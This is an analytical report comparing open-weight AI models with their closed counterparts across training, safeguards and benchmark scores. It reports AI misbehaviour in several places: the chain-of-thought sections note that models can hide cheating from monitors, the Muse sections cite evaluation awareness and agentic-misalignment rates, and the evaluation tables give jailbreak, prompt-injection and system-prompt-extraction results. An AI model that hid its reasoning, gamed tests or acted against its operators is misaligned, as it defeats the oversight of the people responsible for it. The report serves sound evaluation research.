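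Google DeepMind filters the Gemma 4 data to keep benchmark questions out, reduce unsafe output, and make the model less likely to recite its training text. It also removes certain personal and sensitive information. The Muse Glimmer team filters its data with hand-written rules and quality classifiers, and removes duplicates and material that overlaps with benchmarks. Its description of the pre-training data doesn't mention a filter for hazardous knowledge. Neither developer says in these passages whether it applied the same filters to its closed models.

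### How logit distillation works

Meta uses the phrase "distilled from Muse Spark" for several stages of training. In pre-training, it refers to logit distillation, in which the student model learns from the scores the teacher model assigns to possible next tokens.

At each point in a text, a language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns these into probabilities that add up to 1:

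probability of a token = e^(its logit) ÷ (sum of e^(logit) over all tokens)

Distillation reduces the mismatch between the student's probabilities and the teacher's. The Muse Glimmer team names its measure of this mismatch, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, without writing it out. Its usual form is:

loss = sum over all tokens of: teacher's probability × ln(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

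Imagine a vocabulary of three tokens and a text that begins "The capital of Australia is".

| Next token | Teacher's logit | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 1.95 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.5) = 0.236 |
| Sydney | 0.69 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.4) = −0.139 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.1) = 0 |

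The loss is 0.236 − 0.139, or about 0.097, and it would be zero if the two sets of probabilities matched. The push on the student's logit for each token is the teacher's probability minus the student's, so Canberra gets +0.2, Sydney gets −0.2 and Melbourne gets zero. If the student had learned from the text alone, and the next word was "Canberra", the pushes would have been +0.5, −0.4 and −0.1. Melbourne would then have lost probability even though the student already matched the teacher there.

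Storing all of the teacher's logits is impractical with a vocabulary of realistic size. At two bytes each, 202,048 logits per token for 15 trillion tokens of text would take up about 6 million terabytes. Meta logged only the 256 highest logits for each token, roughly 0.13% of the vocabulary.

Cutting off the list biases the student against rare tokens. If Meta kept only the top two logits in the example and rescaled them, the teacher's probabilities would become 0.78 for Canberra, 0.22 for Sydney and zero for Melbourne. The student would learn that "Melbourne" never appears there. To counter this, Meta used distillation for the first 95% of pre-training and then switched to ordinary training on the text, where rare tokens do appear.

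The team then added two phases, which it calls mid-training, before post-training. The first introduced synthetic and specialised data, including reasoning traces. The second extended the length of text the model can handle from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens and added examples of tool use. It didn't use the teacher's logits, because the team considered them less reliable on that kind of material. So a good deal of what Muse Glimmer learned before post-training didn't come directly from Muse Spark's probabilities.

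### Which Muse Spark was the teacher?

The report's account of training identifies the teacher only as "Muse Spark", without a version, size or architecture, and the work it cites for the model is a safety and preparedness report. The model card mentions Muse Spark 1.0, but only to compare risks. On the day Meta released Muse Glimmer, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would soon release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, "our latest foundation model", as quoted in The Indian Express's *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026). He didn't say that 1.2 was the teacher. The article describes the teacher as "much larger" but doesn't give a figure.

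Meta logged the logits "from Muse Spark during its pre-training" and calls this co-distillation. This most naturally means that Meta saved them while Muse Spark was still being trained. If so, Muse Glimmer's teacher at this stage was a series of unfinished models that hadn't yet learned to behave as an assistant or refuse anything, so Muse Glimmer can't have picked up Muse Spark's refusals this way. If it shares them, they came from later training, in which Meta used a more developed Muse Spark as the teacher.

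In co-distillation, a student can use a logged logit only if it is given the same text up to the same point. So for most of its pre-training, Muse Glimmer must have trained on text that was also used to pre-train Muse Spark. This is the strongest evidence of shared data in any of the three cases, though Meta's technical report doesn't state it explicitly. If Muse Glimmer learned a fact at this stage, Muse Spark almost certainly trained on the same source, but Muse Spark may also have trained on much more text that Muse Glimmer never saw.

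As of August, Meta had not disclosed the teacher's size. A third-party catalogue entry, *Muse Spark 1.2*, lists the model's parameters and architecture as "Undisclosed". That entry is now out of date, because Meta revealed the size of 1.2 (816 billion parameters, 42 billion active) when it released Muse Spark Open on 15 October. If the teacher had the same design, it had about 28 times as many total parameters as Muse Glimmer but used only about 1.4 times as many per token.

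That depends on whether versions 1.0 and 1.2 share their pre-training. If Meta pre-trained one model and improved it through post-training, which version was the teacher matters little for this stage, and anyone can now download a closely related model. If Meta pre-trained a new model for 1.2, Muse Glimmer's teacher may be a model whose design nobody outside the company has seen. The technical report came out eleven days after Muse Spark Open, so Meta could have settled this by including the teacher's version number in the report.

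### The statements graded

The table lists the main statements about architecture and training data. "Not given" means that the open model's documents don't give the closed counterpart's value where they describe architecture and pre-training.

| Item | Open sibling | Closed counterpart | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| **gpt-oss-120b** | | **GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini** | |
| Size and design | 36 layers; 116.8B parameters, 5.1B active; 4 of 128 experts | Not given | One-sided |
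| Weight format | MXFP4 for the experts | Not given | One-sided |
| Compute | 2.1 million H100-hours | Not given | One-sided |
| Training tokens | "Trillions" | Not given | One-sided |
| Knowledge cutoff | June 2024 | Not given | One-sided |
| Tokenizer | o200k_harmony, 201,088 tokens | o200k for GPT-4o and o4-mini; o3 not mentioned | Both values, reproducible (GPT-4o and o4-mini) |
| Hazard filter | Reused from GPT-4o | Same filters for GPT-4o; o3 and o4-mini not mentioned | Relational, without values |
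| **Gemma 4 31B** | | **Gemini** | |
| Size and design | Dense; 5 local attention layers to 1 global | Not given | One-sided |
| Compute | 10,240 TPU v6e chips, no duration | Not given | One-sided |
| Training tokens | Not given | Not given | Silence |
| Pre-training method | "Similar" to Gemma 3's | Not given | One-sided |
| Knowledge cutoff | January 2025 | Not given | One-sided |
| Tokenizer | 262,000 entries | Same, with no version number for Gemini | Both values, reproducible |
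| Data filters | Benchmarks, unsafe output, recitation, personal data | Not given | One-sided |
| **Muse Glimmer** | | **Muse Spark** | |
| Size and design | Dense; 52 layers; 29.6B parameters | Not given; 816B (42B active) if the teacher matches Muse Spark 1.2 | One-sided |
| Training tokens | Not given; about 14 to 16 trillion by estimate | Not given | Silence |
| Knowledge cutoff | 4 January 2026 | Not given | One-sided |
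| Tokenizer | Llama 4's, 202,048 tokens | Not given; probably the same | One-sided |
| Pre-training method | Distillation from the top 256 logits for 95% of the run | Named as teacher, without a version | Relational, without values |
| Pre-training text | Web documents, code, STEM, multilingual text, images | Must include most of the same text, by inference from the method | Relational, without values |
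| Data filters | Rules, quality scores, removal of duplicates and benchmark overlap | Not given | One-sided |

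## What reports say about post-training and deployment safeguards

Developers use the word "similar" most when they describe post-training. OpenAI compares gpt-oss's post-training with that of a closed model, while Google DeepMind compares Gemma 4's with that of an older open model. Meta lists the stages of Muse Glimmer's post-training and has published a long safety report on Muse Spark, but the two documents rarely cover the same topics.

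### What "similar to o3" leaves open

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach gpt-oss to reason and use tools, with problems from coding, mathematics, science "and more". In this method, the model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the reasoning behind the best ones more likely. Attempts at mathematics and coding problems can be scored by comparing them with a known answer or running software tests.

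The card names two further methods, both for safety. One, deliberative alignment, teaches a model the developer's written safety policies so that it can recall and apply the relevant rule in its chain of thought before answering. The card doesn't explain how this works. In the version OpenAI published in 2024, the model first learns from example chains of thought that cite the rules. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which a grader with access to the policies scores its answers.

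The instruction hierarchy determines which instructions the model should follow when they conflict. A company that hosts gpt-oss can write a system message, a business that builds an app on it can write a developer message, and the person using the app writes user messages. OpenAI collected examples in which these messages contradicted each other and trained the model to prioritize the system message, then the developer message, then the user message. If the developer message says to keep a password secret and a user asks for it, the model should refuse.

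OpenAI's statement that the reinforcement learning techniques were similar to o3's leaves at least five things open:

- OpenAI doesn't say which graders scored the answers. Two models can go through the same algorithm and come out with different habits if one grader prefers caution and the other prefers brevity.
- The safety examples may differ in number, in topic or in where they draw the line between a harmful request and a merely awkward one.
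- The stages may have come in a different order. Later training can partly undo earlier training, so a model that gets its safety training last may refuse more than one that gets another round of coding practice afterwards.
- The amount of reinforcement learning is unknown. The 2.1 million H100-hours appear under pre-training, and the card's account of post-training has no figure of its own.
- o3 ran inside ChatGPT, while gpt-oss had no users before its release. The card's description of the post-training data doesn't mention conversations from OpenAI's products, so readers can't tell whether either model learned from them.

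OpenAI also says that gpt-oss has a personality similar to the models in ChatGPT "because of the similar RL techniques". This explanation is surprising because training on mathematics and coding seems unlikely to give two models the same tone. Shared graders or examples of good answers would explain the similarity better, but the card doesn't mention either. Outsiders could test whether the personalities are similar by giving both models a few hundred questions and asking people to guess which model wrote each answer.

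Sharing a training method doesn't guarantee that models will follow the instruction hierarchy equally well. OpenAI reports that both gpt-oss models generally do worse than o4-mini on its instruction hierarchy tests, and that it would need more research to understand why. If OpenAI can't explain the gap even with access to the models, outsiders can't predict such gaps from a developer's description of its methods as "similar".

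### Who graded the chain of thought?

OpenAI decided not to put "any direct optimization pressure on the CoT" (chain of thought) of either gpt-oss model, because penalising "bad thoughts" can teach a model to hide them and keep misbehaving. OpenAI hoped other researchers would use the models to study CoT monitoring, so this disclosure is especially likely to be used in claims that findings from the open models also apply to closed ones.

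The statement is more precise than anything else in the card's account of post-training, but OpenAI doesn't define "direct optimization pressure" where it uses the term. "Direct" most naturally means that no grader rewarded or penalised the model for the content of its reasoning. Indirect pressure is still possible because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to sound harmless could make the reasoning sound more harmless too. The published version of deliberative alignment also fine-tunes the model on selected chains of thought, which most people would call pressure on their content. If OpenAI trained gpt-oss that way, it must be using "optimization pressure" to mean only rewards and penalties.

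The gpt-oss card doesn't establish whether OpenAI put direct pressure on o3's chain of thought. According to the card, OpenAI used techniques similar to o3's and put no direct pressure on gpt-oss's chain of thought, but two recipes can be similar overall and still differ in this respect. OpenAI presents the choice as a decision about its two open-weight models, with benefits for the people who download them. It may have had the same policy for every model at the time, or it may have been stricter with the ones it was releasing to researchers. Readers need a separate statement about o3, and another for each later flagship, because a developer can change its policy between releases.

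A developer making such a statement would also have to say what it covers. If it said only that its automated graders are never shown the flagship's chain of thought, readers could rule out the most obvious way of teaching a model to hide bad thoughts, but they would not know whether human raters read the reasoning, or whether the developer fine-tuned the model on selected traces or penalised long ones.

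Researchers can still learn something about flagships from gpt-oss. If gpt-oss sometimes cheats without mentioning it in its reasoning, and OpenAI is correct that it did not directly penalise that reasoning in training, then a developer's promise not to penalise a flagship's reasoning is not enough to make a monitor reliable. But a monitor that catches 90% of gpt-oss's cheating might catch a much smaller share of o3's.

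Meta has disclosed something about its closed model instead. According to Help Net Security's *Meta’s Muse Spark takes AI a step closer to personal superintelligence* (2026), the company said that its reinforcement learning for Muse Spark "maximizes correctness subject to a penalty on thinking time". A simple version of such a rule would be:

reward = share of answers correct − 0.01 × thousands of tokens of reasoning

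A model that reasons for 10,000 tokens and gets 90% of answers right would earn a reward of 0.90 − 0.10, or 0.80. If it reasoned for 4,000 tokens and got 85% right, it would earn 0.85 − 0.04, or 0.81, so training would favour the shorter reasoning. The length penalty doesn't depend on what the reasoning says, but any remark that doesn't help with the answer, such as an admission of cheating, adds tokens and so lowers the reward. The penalty might therefore unintentionally make monitoring harder.

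IT-Online's reprint of Meta's Muse Glimmer announcement doesn't specify whether the open model had the same penalty. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to vary the length of its chains of thought across three effort levels, but its description of that training doesn't explain how. OpenAI's statement about content covers only its open models, and Meta's statement about length covers only its closed one, so readers can't compare either company's open and closed models on these points.

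### Gemma 4 and the trail back to Gemma 3

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, apart from the new thinking mode. As with pre-training, the comparison is only to another open model, and the post-training section doesn't mention Gemini. For the thinking mode, the report cites OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1, a competitor's closed model. The citation credits an idea but doesn't explain how Google DeepMind trained Gemma to reason.

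The thinking mode is a large exception to "similar". Gemma 4 31B scores 89.2% on the 2026 AIME, while Gemma 3 27B scores 20.8%. Other improvements must have contributed, but much of the gain probably comes from training in reasoning, which a comparison with Gemma 3 can't cover. The team doesn't say in the post-training section whether it used reinforcement learning for this training or whether any grader read the reasoning. Researchers studying chain-of-thought monitoring therefore know less about how Google trained Gemma 4's reasoning than about how OpenAI trained gpt-oss's.

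Google DeepMind discloses more about how it chose its post-training data. Its report says the team removed duplicates and examples with certain personal information, unsafe or toxic outputs, or "mistaken self-identification data". The last item hints that some of the candidate data may have come from other models, since a model can learn to call itself by the wrong name from text that another model wrote. Gemini would be an obvious source, but the report doesn't say so.

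The team also included examples that encourage the model to hedge, attribute claims to the text it is given, and decline when it might otherwise make something up. A researcher who finds that Gemma 4 often hedges or declines to answer may be seeing the effect of these examples. The report doesn't say whether Gemini was also trained on them.

Gemma and Gemini seem to have much the same rules. Google DeepMind says it aligns Gemma with Google's safety policies, which cover the company's generative models in general and prohibit hate speech, harassment and dangerous instructions, among other things. The shared policies make it more likely that both models will refuse a flagrant request, but they are little help in predicting responses to borderline requests, which depend on how each team turned the rules into training examples.

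### What Muse Glimmer could have learned from Muse Spark

Meta's announcement, as reprinted by IT-Online, says that Muse Glimmer's pre-training used a "similar data mix as the teacher". This fits the inference from co-distillation that Muse Glimmer and its teacher saw much of the same text. Meta then post-trained Muse Glimmer on general, reasoning, coding and agentic tasks, using supervised fine-tuning, on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning.

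In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own answer and the teacher scores it token by token, whereas in logit distillation during pre-training, the student learns from text that somebody else wrote. If a student acting as an agent calls the wrong tool in its third step, the teacher's probabilities can still show it how to continue from there, even though the teacher would rarely have made that mistake. A student that only copied clean examples would get little practice at recovering from its own errors.

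If Muse Glimmer inherited any of Muse Spark's manner or refusals, it was probably at this stage. Muse Spark often says that it thinks it is taking a test, especially on public benchmarks, and outsiders could check whether Muse Glimmer inherited this habit. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 2026, says that the testing organisation Apollo Research found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model. Anyone who runs Muse Glimmer can count the remarks about being tested in its chain of thought. If they are much more common than in other open models of its size, Muse Glimmer probably picked up the habit from its teacher. A low count would be harder to interpret, because later training could have removed the remarks.

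Meta lists Muse Glimmer's safety training separately from the rest of its training. Supervised fine-tuning used curated examples of safe behaviour, including handling permissions and resisting prompt injection (instructions hidden in a web page or file that the model reads). Reinforcement learning penalised policy violations and rewarded helpful answers to legitimate requests. Meta also used synthetic examples to teach the model to recognise sensitive data, share as little of it as possible and keep work on the user's own device when possible. Keeping work on the device suits a model for home computers, and Meta would have had less reason to teach this to Muse Spark, which ran on the company's servers.

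The model card doesn't say whether Muse Spark was the teacher in any of this safety training. If both models refuse the same request, Muse Glimmer may have learned to refuse it from Muse Spark or separately.

In its launch post for Muse Spark, Meta credits the model's refusals on biological and chemical weapons to "pretraining data filtering, safety-focused post-training, and system-level guardrails". The data filtering probably also affected Muse Glimmer, at least during the part of pre-training that used the teacher's logits. The safety-focused post-training may have affected it through on-policy distillation, but the system-level guardrails did not come with Glimmer's weights.

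### Safeguards outside the weights

The table summarises the filters, hidden system prompts and account controls that each developer describes for its closed product, and what the developer offers people who download the open model instead.

| Open sibling | Safeguards around the closed product | What comes with the open release |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | "System-level protections", which the card doesn't list | Advice to add safeguards; later, separate open models for labelling content |
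| Gemma 4 | The Gemma 4 report doesn't describe Gemini's | Guidelines and a toolkit for responsible use |
| Muse Glimmer | Refusal mechanisms, detection of persistent misuse, long-term monitoring of possible threat actors | Advice to add guardrails, such as human confirmation of irreversible actions |
| Muse Spark Open | Controls on Meta's own services | Additional safety post-training |

OpenAI tells developers who deploy gpt-oss to filter, moderate or summarise the models' chains of thought before showing them to users. It didn't restrict the chains of thought, so they can contain invented facts and language that breaks its safety policies.

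Twelve weeks after gpt-oss, OpenAI released two open models that can serve as classifiers. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) explains that they are versions of gpt-oss with further post-training, and that they label content according to a policy the deployer supplies. A company can put one in front of its chatbot, but it can't reproduce ChatGPT's protections without knowing OpenAI's policies and what OpenAI does with flagged content. Because the weights from before and after the extra training are both public, researchers can also measure how far a finding about gpt-oss still holds after a known change in post-training.

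Google DeepMind ran all of its safety tests on Gemma 4 without filters, so the "minimal policy violations" it reports describe the model alone. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* says that Gemma 4 goes through the same safety evaluations as Gemini, but it doesn't say whether Gemini was tested with filters on, so readers can't treat the two sets of results as comparable.

Meta describes its closed product's safeguards in the most detail, because it needed them to justify the release. According to its safety report, Muse Spark without mitigations met the company's threshold for "high risk" in chemistry and biology. Meta measured most of the headline results on the model itself, but several refusal rates on the deployed system. That system refused 98.0% of the requests in a biology set called BioTIER. If researchers ran the same test on the Muse Glimmer weights and got 80%, they couldn't attribute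 the 18-point gap to the models, because the deployed system's guardrails might account for some or all of it.

For cyber misuse, Meta reports that attacks succeeded 9.0% of the time against Muse Spark and 8.2% against Meta AI, the product that uses it, so the safeguards made a difference of less than one percentage point. The difference could be much larger in biology, where Meta considered the underlying risk higher, but the BioTIER score alone isn't enough to tell.

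Despite its resources, Meta, like other outsiders, could not test its competitors' closed models without their safeguards. It left Claude Opus 4.6 out of its chemistry and biology capability results because the model refused so often. For social engineering, it compared Muse Spark with open models because it could reach the closed ones only through services with their own defences.

Safeguards also have to fit the product, which can change quickly. The April report treats most attacks through a user's connected third-party tools as a future concern because Meta AI did not yet make them possible. Meta's later *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* describes an updated model that outside developers can use through an API with tool calling. A comparison between Muse Glimmer and "Muse Spark" therefore has to specify both the product and the model version.

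Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training to make up for the missing safeguards. Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), relaying a SiliconANGLE story, describes this training as suited to use outside the controls on Meta's services. The open and closed versions therefore differ in both their training and the safeguards around them. The open model may refuse more than the closed model does without its filters, but less than the closed model does with them.

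Open releases let users inspect the text that software adds around their messages. Muse Glimmer's files contain a template that turns a conversation into the format the model expects and includes an instruction about how hard to think, which is "high" by default. Meta warns that an earlier version of the template could leave this default in place alongside a different instruction from the user, and it advises people to download the files again. Researchers who used the earlier files may have tested the model at a different effort level from the one they reported. They can check the old template for this problem, but outsiders could not check for a similar mistake in a closed model's hidden system prompt.

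## What side-by-side evaluations show

In a paired evaluation, a developer runs the same test on its open and closed models under the same stated conditions and publishes both results, which is more precise than calling the models "similar." OpenAI did this for gpt-oss on about twenty tests. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* has no Gemini scores, and Meta's main results table for Muse Glimmer has no Muse Spark column.

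### Safety scores for gpt-oss and o4-mini

OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), claims that the open models "perform comparably to our frontier models on internal safety benchmarks". The table shows the scores from the model card, published the same day, as percentages. Higher is better in every row, and the last column is gpt-oss-120b's score minus o4-mini's.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini | Gap |
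|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Disallowed content (Production Benchmarks)** | | | | |
| Non-violent hate | 89.5 | 90.1 | 83.2 | +6.3 |
| Personal data | 88.8 | 92.1 | 84.7 | +4.1 |
| Harassment, threatening | 83.2 | 81.9 | 69.5 | +13.7 |
| Sexual, illicit | 91.9 | 85.2 | 85.7 | +6.2 |
| Sexual, minors | 96.7 | 86.6 | 86.2 | +10.5 |
| Extremism | 93.2 | 95.1 | 93.2 | 0 |
| Hate, threatening | 89.8 | 82.9 | 79.5 | +10.3 |
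| Illicit, non-violent | 69.2 | 65.6 | 65.8 | +3.4 |
| Illicit, violent | 81.7 | 74.4 | 84.5 | −2.8 |
| Self-harm, intent | 95.0 | 89.3 | 86.2 | +8.8 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 91.0 | 89.9 | 90.1 | +0.9 |
| **Jailbreaks** | | | | |
| Non-violent crime | 97.9 | 96.0 | 98.0 | −0.1 |
| Violence | 98.3 | 97.9 | 99.1 | −0.8 |
| Abuse, disinformation, hate | 99.3 | 98.2 | 98.2 | +1.1 |
| Sexual content | 98.9 | 97.0 | 97.4 | +1.5 |
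| **Instruction hierarchy** | | | | |
| Keeping the system prompt secret | 83.2 | 88.1 | 99.3 | −16.1 |
| Resisting prompt injection | 78.0 | 63.9 | 91.7 | −13.7 |
| Protecting a phrase (system message) | 91.2 | 79.3 | 93.7 | −2.5 |
| Protecting a password (system message) | 96.5 | 94.7 | 98.2 | −1.7 |
| Protecting a phrase (developer message) | 90.9 | 66.1 | 91.2 | −0.3 |
| Protecting a password (developer message) | 100.0 | 94.6 | 94.7 | +5.3 |
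| **Social bias (BBQ)** | | | | |
| Ambiguous questions | 87 | 79 | 82 | +5 |
| Disambiguated questions | 90 | 89 | 95 | −5 |

A language model graded the answers in the disallowed-content and jailbreak tests, and the score is the share it judged "not unsafe". A safe answer counts even if the tested model didn't refuse. The Production Benchmarks are long conversations meant to resemble real use. The jailbreak test, StrongReject, adds known jailbreaks to forbidden requests.

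gpt-oss-120b scores higher than o4-mini in nine of the eleven disallowed-content categories. The table shows both open models trailing o4-mini on violent illicit requests, though OpenAI notes this only for the smaller one.

On the instruction hierarchy tests, though, gpt-oss-120b mostly did worse than o4-mini. Users tricked gpt-oss-120b into revealing its system prompt in 16.8% of tests, compared with 0.7% for o4-mini. OpenAI concludes that developers using gpt-oss may be less able to stop jailbreaks with a stricter system message than OpenAI is with o4-mini. OpenAI is more positive in the launch post, writing in a caption to one example that gpt-oss-120b "robustly follows system instructions in its output".

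The word "comparably" is defensible only on average, because the differences between gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini roughly cancel. gpt-oss-120b has a higher unweighted mean across the eleven content categories (88.2% versus 82.6%) but a lower mean across the six instruction hierarchy tests (90.0% versus 94.8%).

OpenAI and outside researchers also need different things from the comparison. To reassure customers, OpenAI has to show that the open model isn't much less safe than the closed one, so a large lead for the open model is good news. Researchers who want to apply findings from the open model to the closed one need the two to score similarly, so a large gap is equally bad in either direction. For example, gpt-oss-120b handled threatening harassment safely 83% of the time, and anyone who assumed the same of o4-mini would overestimate its rate by 14 points.

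Both gpt-oss models score much closer to o4-mini on an older test, the Standard Disallowed Content Evaluation, generally within one or two points. But nearly every score is above 95%, and OpenAI considers the test too easy to be useful any more. When scores are this high, a small gap can also mean a large relative difference in how often models give unsafe answers. On violent jailbreaks, gpt-oss-120b scored 98.3% and o4-mini scored 99.1%, which means gpt-oss-120b gave unsafe answers nearly twice as often (1.7% of the time against 0.9%).

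### Gaps that disappear in averages

BBQ asks questions about people from different social groups. In the ambiguous questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, and the model should say that it can't tell. In the disambiguated questions, the text does contain the answer. OpenAI reports "about parity" with o4-mini, and the mean of the two scores is 88.5% for both o4-mini and gpt-oss-120b. But gpt-oss-120b scores five points higher on the ambiguous questions and five points lower on the disambiguated ones, a difference that matters to researchers studying bias. It may be less willing to commit to an answer, which would help on the first kind of question and hurt on the second.

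MMMLU, a set of exam questions that professionals translated into 14 languages, has the same problem. At high effort, gpt-oss-120b averages 81.3% and o4-mini 85.2%, a gap of 3.9 points. The gap is 2.1 points in Spanish, but 8.4 in Yoruba (62.4% against 70.8%) and 9.0 in Swahili. Without Yoruba and Swahili, the average gap would be 3.1 points. gpt-oss-120b averages slightly higher than o3-mini, 81.3% to 80.7%, but scores lower in both of those languages. OpenAI describes the gpt-oss training data as "mostly English", which probably explains part of this. It doesn't give the language mix for the closed models.

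Gaps also vary between tests of the same ability. SimpleQA has about four thousand short factual questions, and PersonQA covers facts about people. None of the models could browse the web.

| Test | Result | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Correct | 16.8% | 6.7% | 23.4% |
| | Wrong ("hallucination rate") | 78.2% | 91.4% | 75.0% |
| | Neither | 5.0% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
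| PersonQA | Correct | 29.8% | 15.5% | 35.6% |
| | Wrong ("hallucination rate") | 49.1% | 53.2% | 36.1% |
| | Neither | 21.1% | 31.3% | 28.3% |

The "neither" rows were calculated by subtraction and presumably count the questions a model declined to answer. gpt-oss-120b hallucinates 3.2 points more often than o4-mini on SimpleQA, but about 13 points more often on PersonQA, where its rate is 49%. OpenAI expected the open models to do worse because smaller models know less, but that doesn't explain why gpt-oss-120b declines more often than o4-mini on one test and less often on the other.

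### Capability scores

OpenAI ran the gpt-oss models at high effort for its capability charts.

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, with tools | 96.6 | 96.0 | 98.7 | 95.2 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 97.9 | 98.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science), no tools | 80.1 | 71.5 | 81.4 | 83.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 19.0 | 17.3 | 17.7 | 24.9 |
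| MMLU (college exams) | 90.0 | 85.3 | 93.0 | 93.4 |
| Codeforces (Elo rating), with tools | 2622 | 2516 | 2719 | 2706 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 62.4 | 60.7 | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| Tau-Bench Retail (tool use) | 67.8 | 54.8 | 65.6 | 70.4 |
| HealthBench | 57.6 | 42.5 | 50.1 | 59.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 90.0 | 82.6 | 91.8 | 92.8 |

In the launch post, OpenAI claims that gpt-oss-120b "matches or exceeds" o4-mini on Codeforces, MMLU, Humanity's Last Exam and Tau-Bench, and outperforms it on HealthBench and both years of AIME. The model card's figures support the claims about Humanity's Last Exam, Tau-Bench and HealthBench, but contradict those about Codeforces, MMLU and both years of AIME. The post may rely on runs with different settings, but its text doesn't mention any. The card's wording, that gpt-oss-120b "approaches" o4-mini, fits the numbers better.

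The models' ranking also differs between the two HealthBench rows. gpt-oss-120b leads o4-mini by 7.5 points on the full set of health conversations but trails it by 1.8 points on the subset that several physicians validated.

### Which closed model to compare with

gpt-oss-120b is 1.3 points ahead of o4-mini on Humanity's Last Exam and 5.9 points behind o3. On MMMLU, its deficit nearly doubles, from 3.9 points to 7.5, if o3 replaces o4-mini. The choice of counterpart therefore matters about as much as the choice of test.

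The capability charts include o3, but the safety tables use only o4-mini and, for disallowed content, GPT-4o, which has no reasoning stage. OpenAI's claim about its "frontier models" is therefore based on one small reasoning model and one older chat model. The card doesn't show whether o3 avoids revealing its system prompt as reliably as o4-mini does.

There is still a decent case for comparing gpt-oss-120b with o4-mini, because customers deciding whether to run gpt-oss-120b themselves would probably otherwise have bought something of that class. OpenAI also links the two more closely in the launch post than in the card. In the card, it likens its reinforcement learning techniques to o3's, but in the post it says it post-trained the models with "a similar process as used for o4-mini", including supervised fine-tuning and a large reinforcement learning stage. These descriptions could both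 be true. OpenAI also says in the post that it did not directly supervise gpt-oss's chain of thought, in line with its principles since o1-preview, its first reasoning model. This suggests that it treated o3 and o4-mini the same way, though it doesn't say so outright.

### How comparisons age

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, so the comparisons with o3 and o4-mini covered its best closed models for only two days.

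Meta's reports on Muse Spark give some idea of how much one update can change a model's scores. In July 2026, Meta published scores for version 1.1 next to those for 1.0, the version it is built on. The score on ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures, rose from 87.3% to 88.0%. The jailbreak success rate on StrongREJECT v2 fell from 25.2% to 0.5%. Misbehaviour on Agentic Misalignment, which puts a model in situations that tempt it to act against its operators, fell from 47.7% to 1.1%. After the update, an earlier comparison between an open model and Muse Spark 1.0 would still have been roughly right about laboratory knowledge but badly wrong about jailbreaks. This is only one update, and knowledge isn't always the stable part. But a developer can change how a model responds to attacks without pre-training it again, so safety comparisons will probably tend to go out of date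 first.

The tests also change between reports. Meta reported a StrongREJECT v2 rate of 44.6% for Muse Spark 1.0 in April but 25.2% in July. Its figure for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also fell, from 81.7% to 51.0%. Since the rates for two unrelated models fell by similar proportions, Meta probably changed the attacks or the grading. Subtracting Muse Spark 1.1's July score from 1.0's April score would therefore overstate the improvement by 19 points.

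Muse Glimmer's risk comparison with Muse Spark 1.0 was already out of date when Glimmer was released. That day, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent benchmarking company, named version 1.2 as Meta's flagship.

### Gemma without Gemini

As with training, Google DeepMind mostly compares Gemma 4's scores with those of its own earlier open models. The main benchmark table in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* includes only one model from outside the Gemma 4 family, Gemma 3 27B.

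The one comparison with a closed model comes from Arena, where people see two anonymous answers side by side and choose the better one. On 19 June 2026, Gemma 4 31B had a rating of 1451 (plus or minus 8) and the top model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had 1508 (plus or minus 9). Under the usual Elo formula, a 57-point gap means people would prefer Gemma's answer to Claude's about 42% of the time. Google DeepMind included Claude "for scale" and otherwise listed only open models. A reader could look for Gemini on Arena, but the comparison would mainly measure what people like in an answer.

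Google DeepMind gives no safety scores for either Gemma 4 or Gemini, and reports only that Gemma 4 shows "major improvements" over earlier Gemma models. It says both families go through the same safety evaluations. If so, the company already has most of the data for a side-by-side comparison and has chosen not to publish it.

### Rebuilding the missing Muse table

Meta's main table compares Muse Glimmer with Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6-27B. Like OpenAI's summary, Meta's is more favorable to its model than the scores are. *Muse Glimmer 30B* concludes that the model surpasses open models of comparable size on agentic benchmarks, but Qwen leads on five of the twelve agentic and coding benchmarks in the model card.

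Readers can try to find the missing Muse Spark results in Meta's other documents. This works best for six tests of scientific knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. The tests are presumably the same for both models, because Meta refers readers of Glimmer's card to the Muse Spark safety report for the methods.

| Test (% correct) | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark 1.0 | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
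| MBCT | 41.5 | 54.4 | 53.2 |
| HPCT | 52.3 | 55.7 | 61.9 |
| VCT | 37.0 | 49.7 | 52.0 |
| WMDP, biology | 86.5 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 75.2 | 85.6 | 87.0 |
| ProtocolQA | 80.2 | 87.3 | 88.0 |

Muse Glimmer trails version 1.0 by 2 to 13 points. Distillation didn't transfer all of the teacher's capabilities, and the loss was uneven. Even these rows aren't fully paired, because Meta doesn't give Glimmer's effort level for them.

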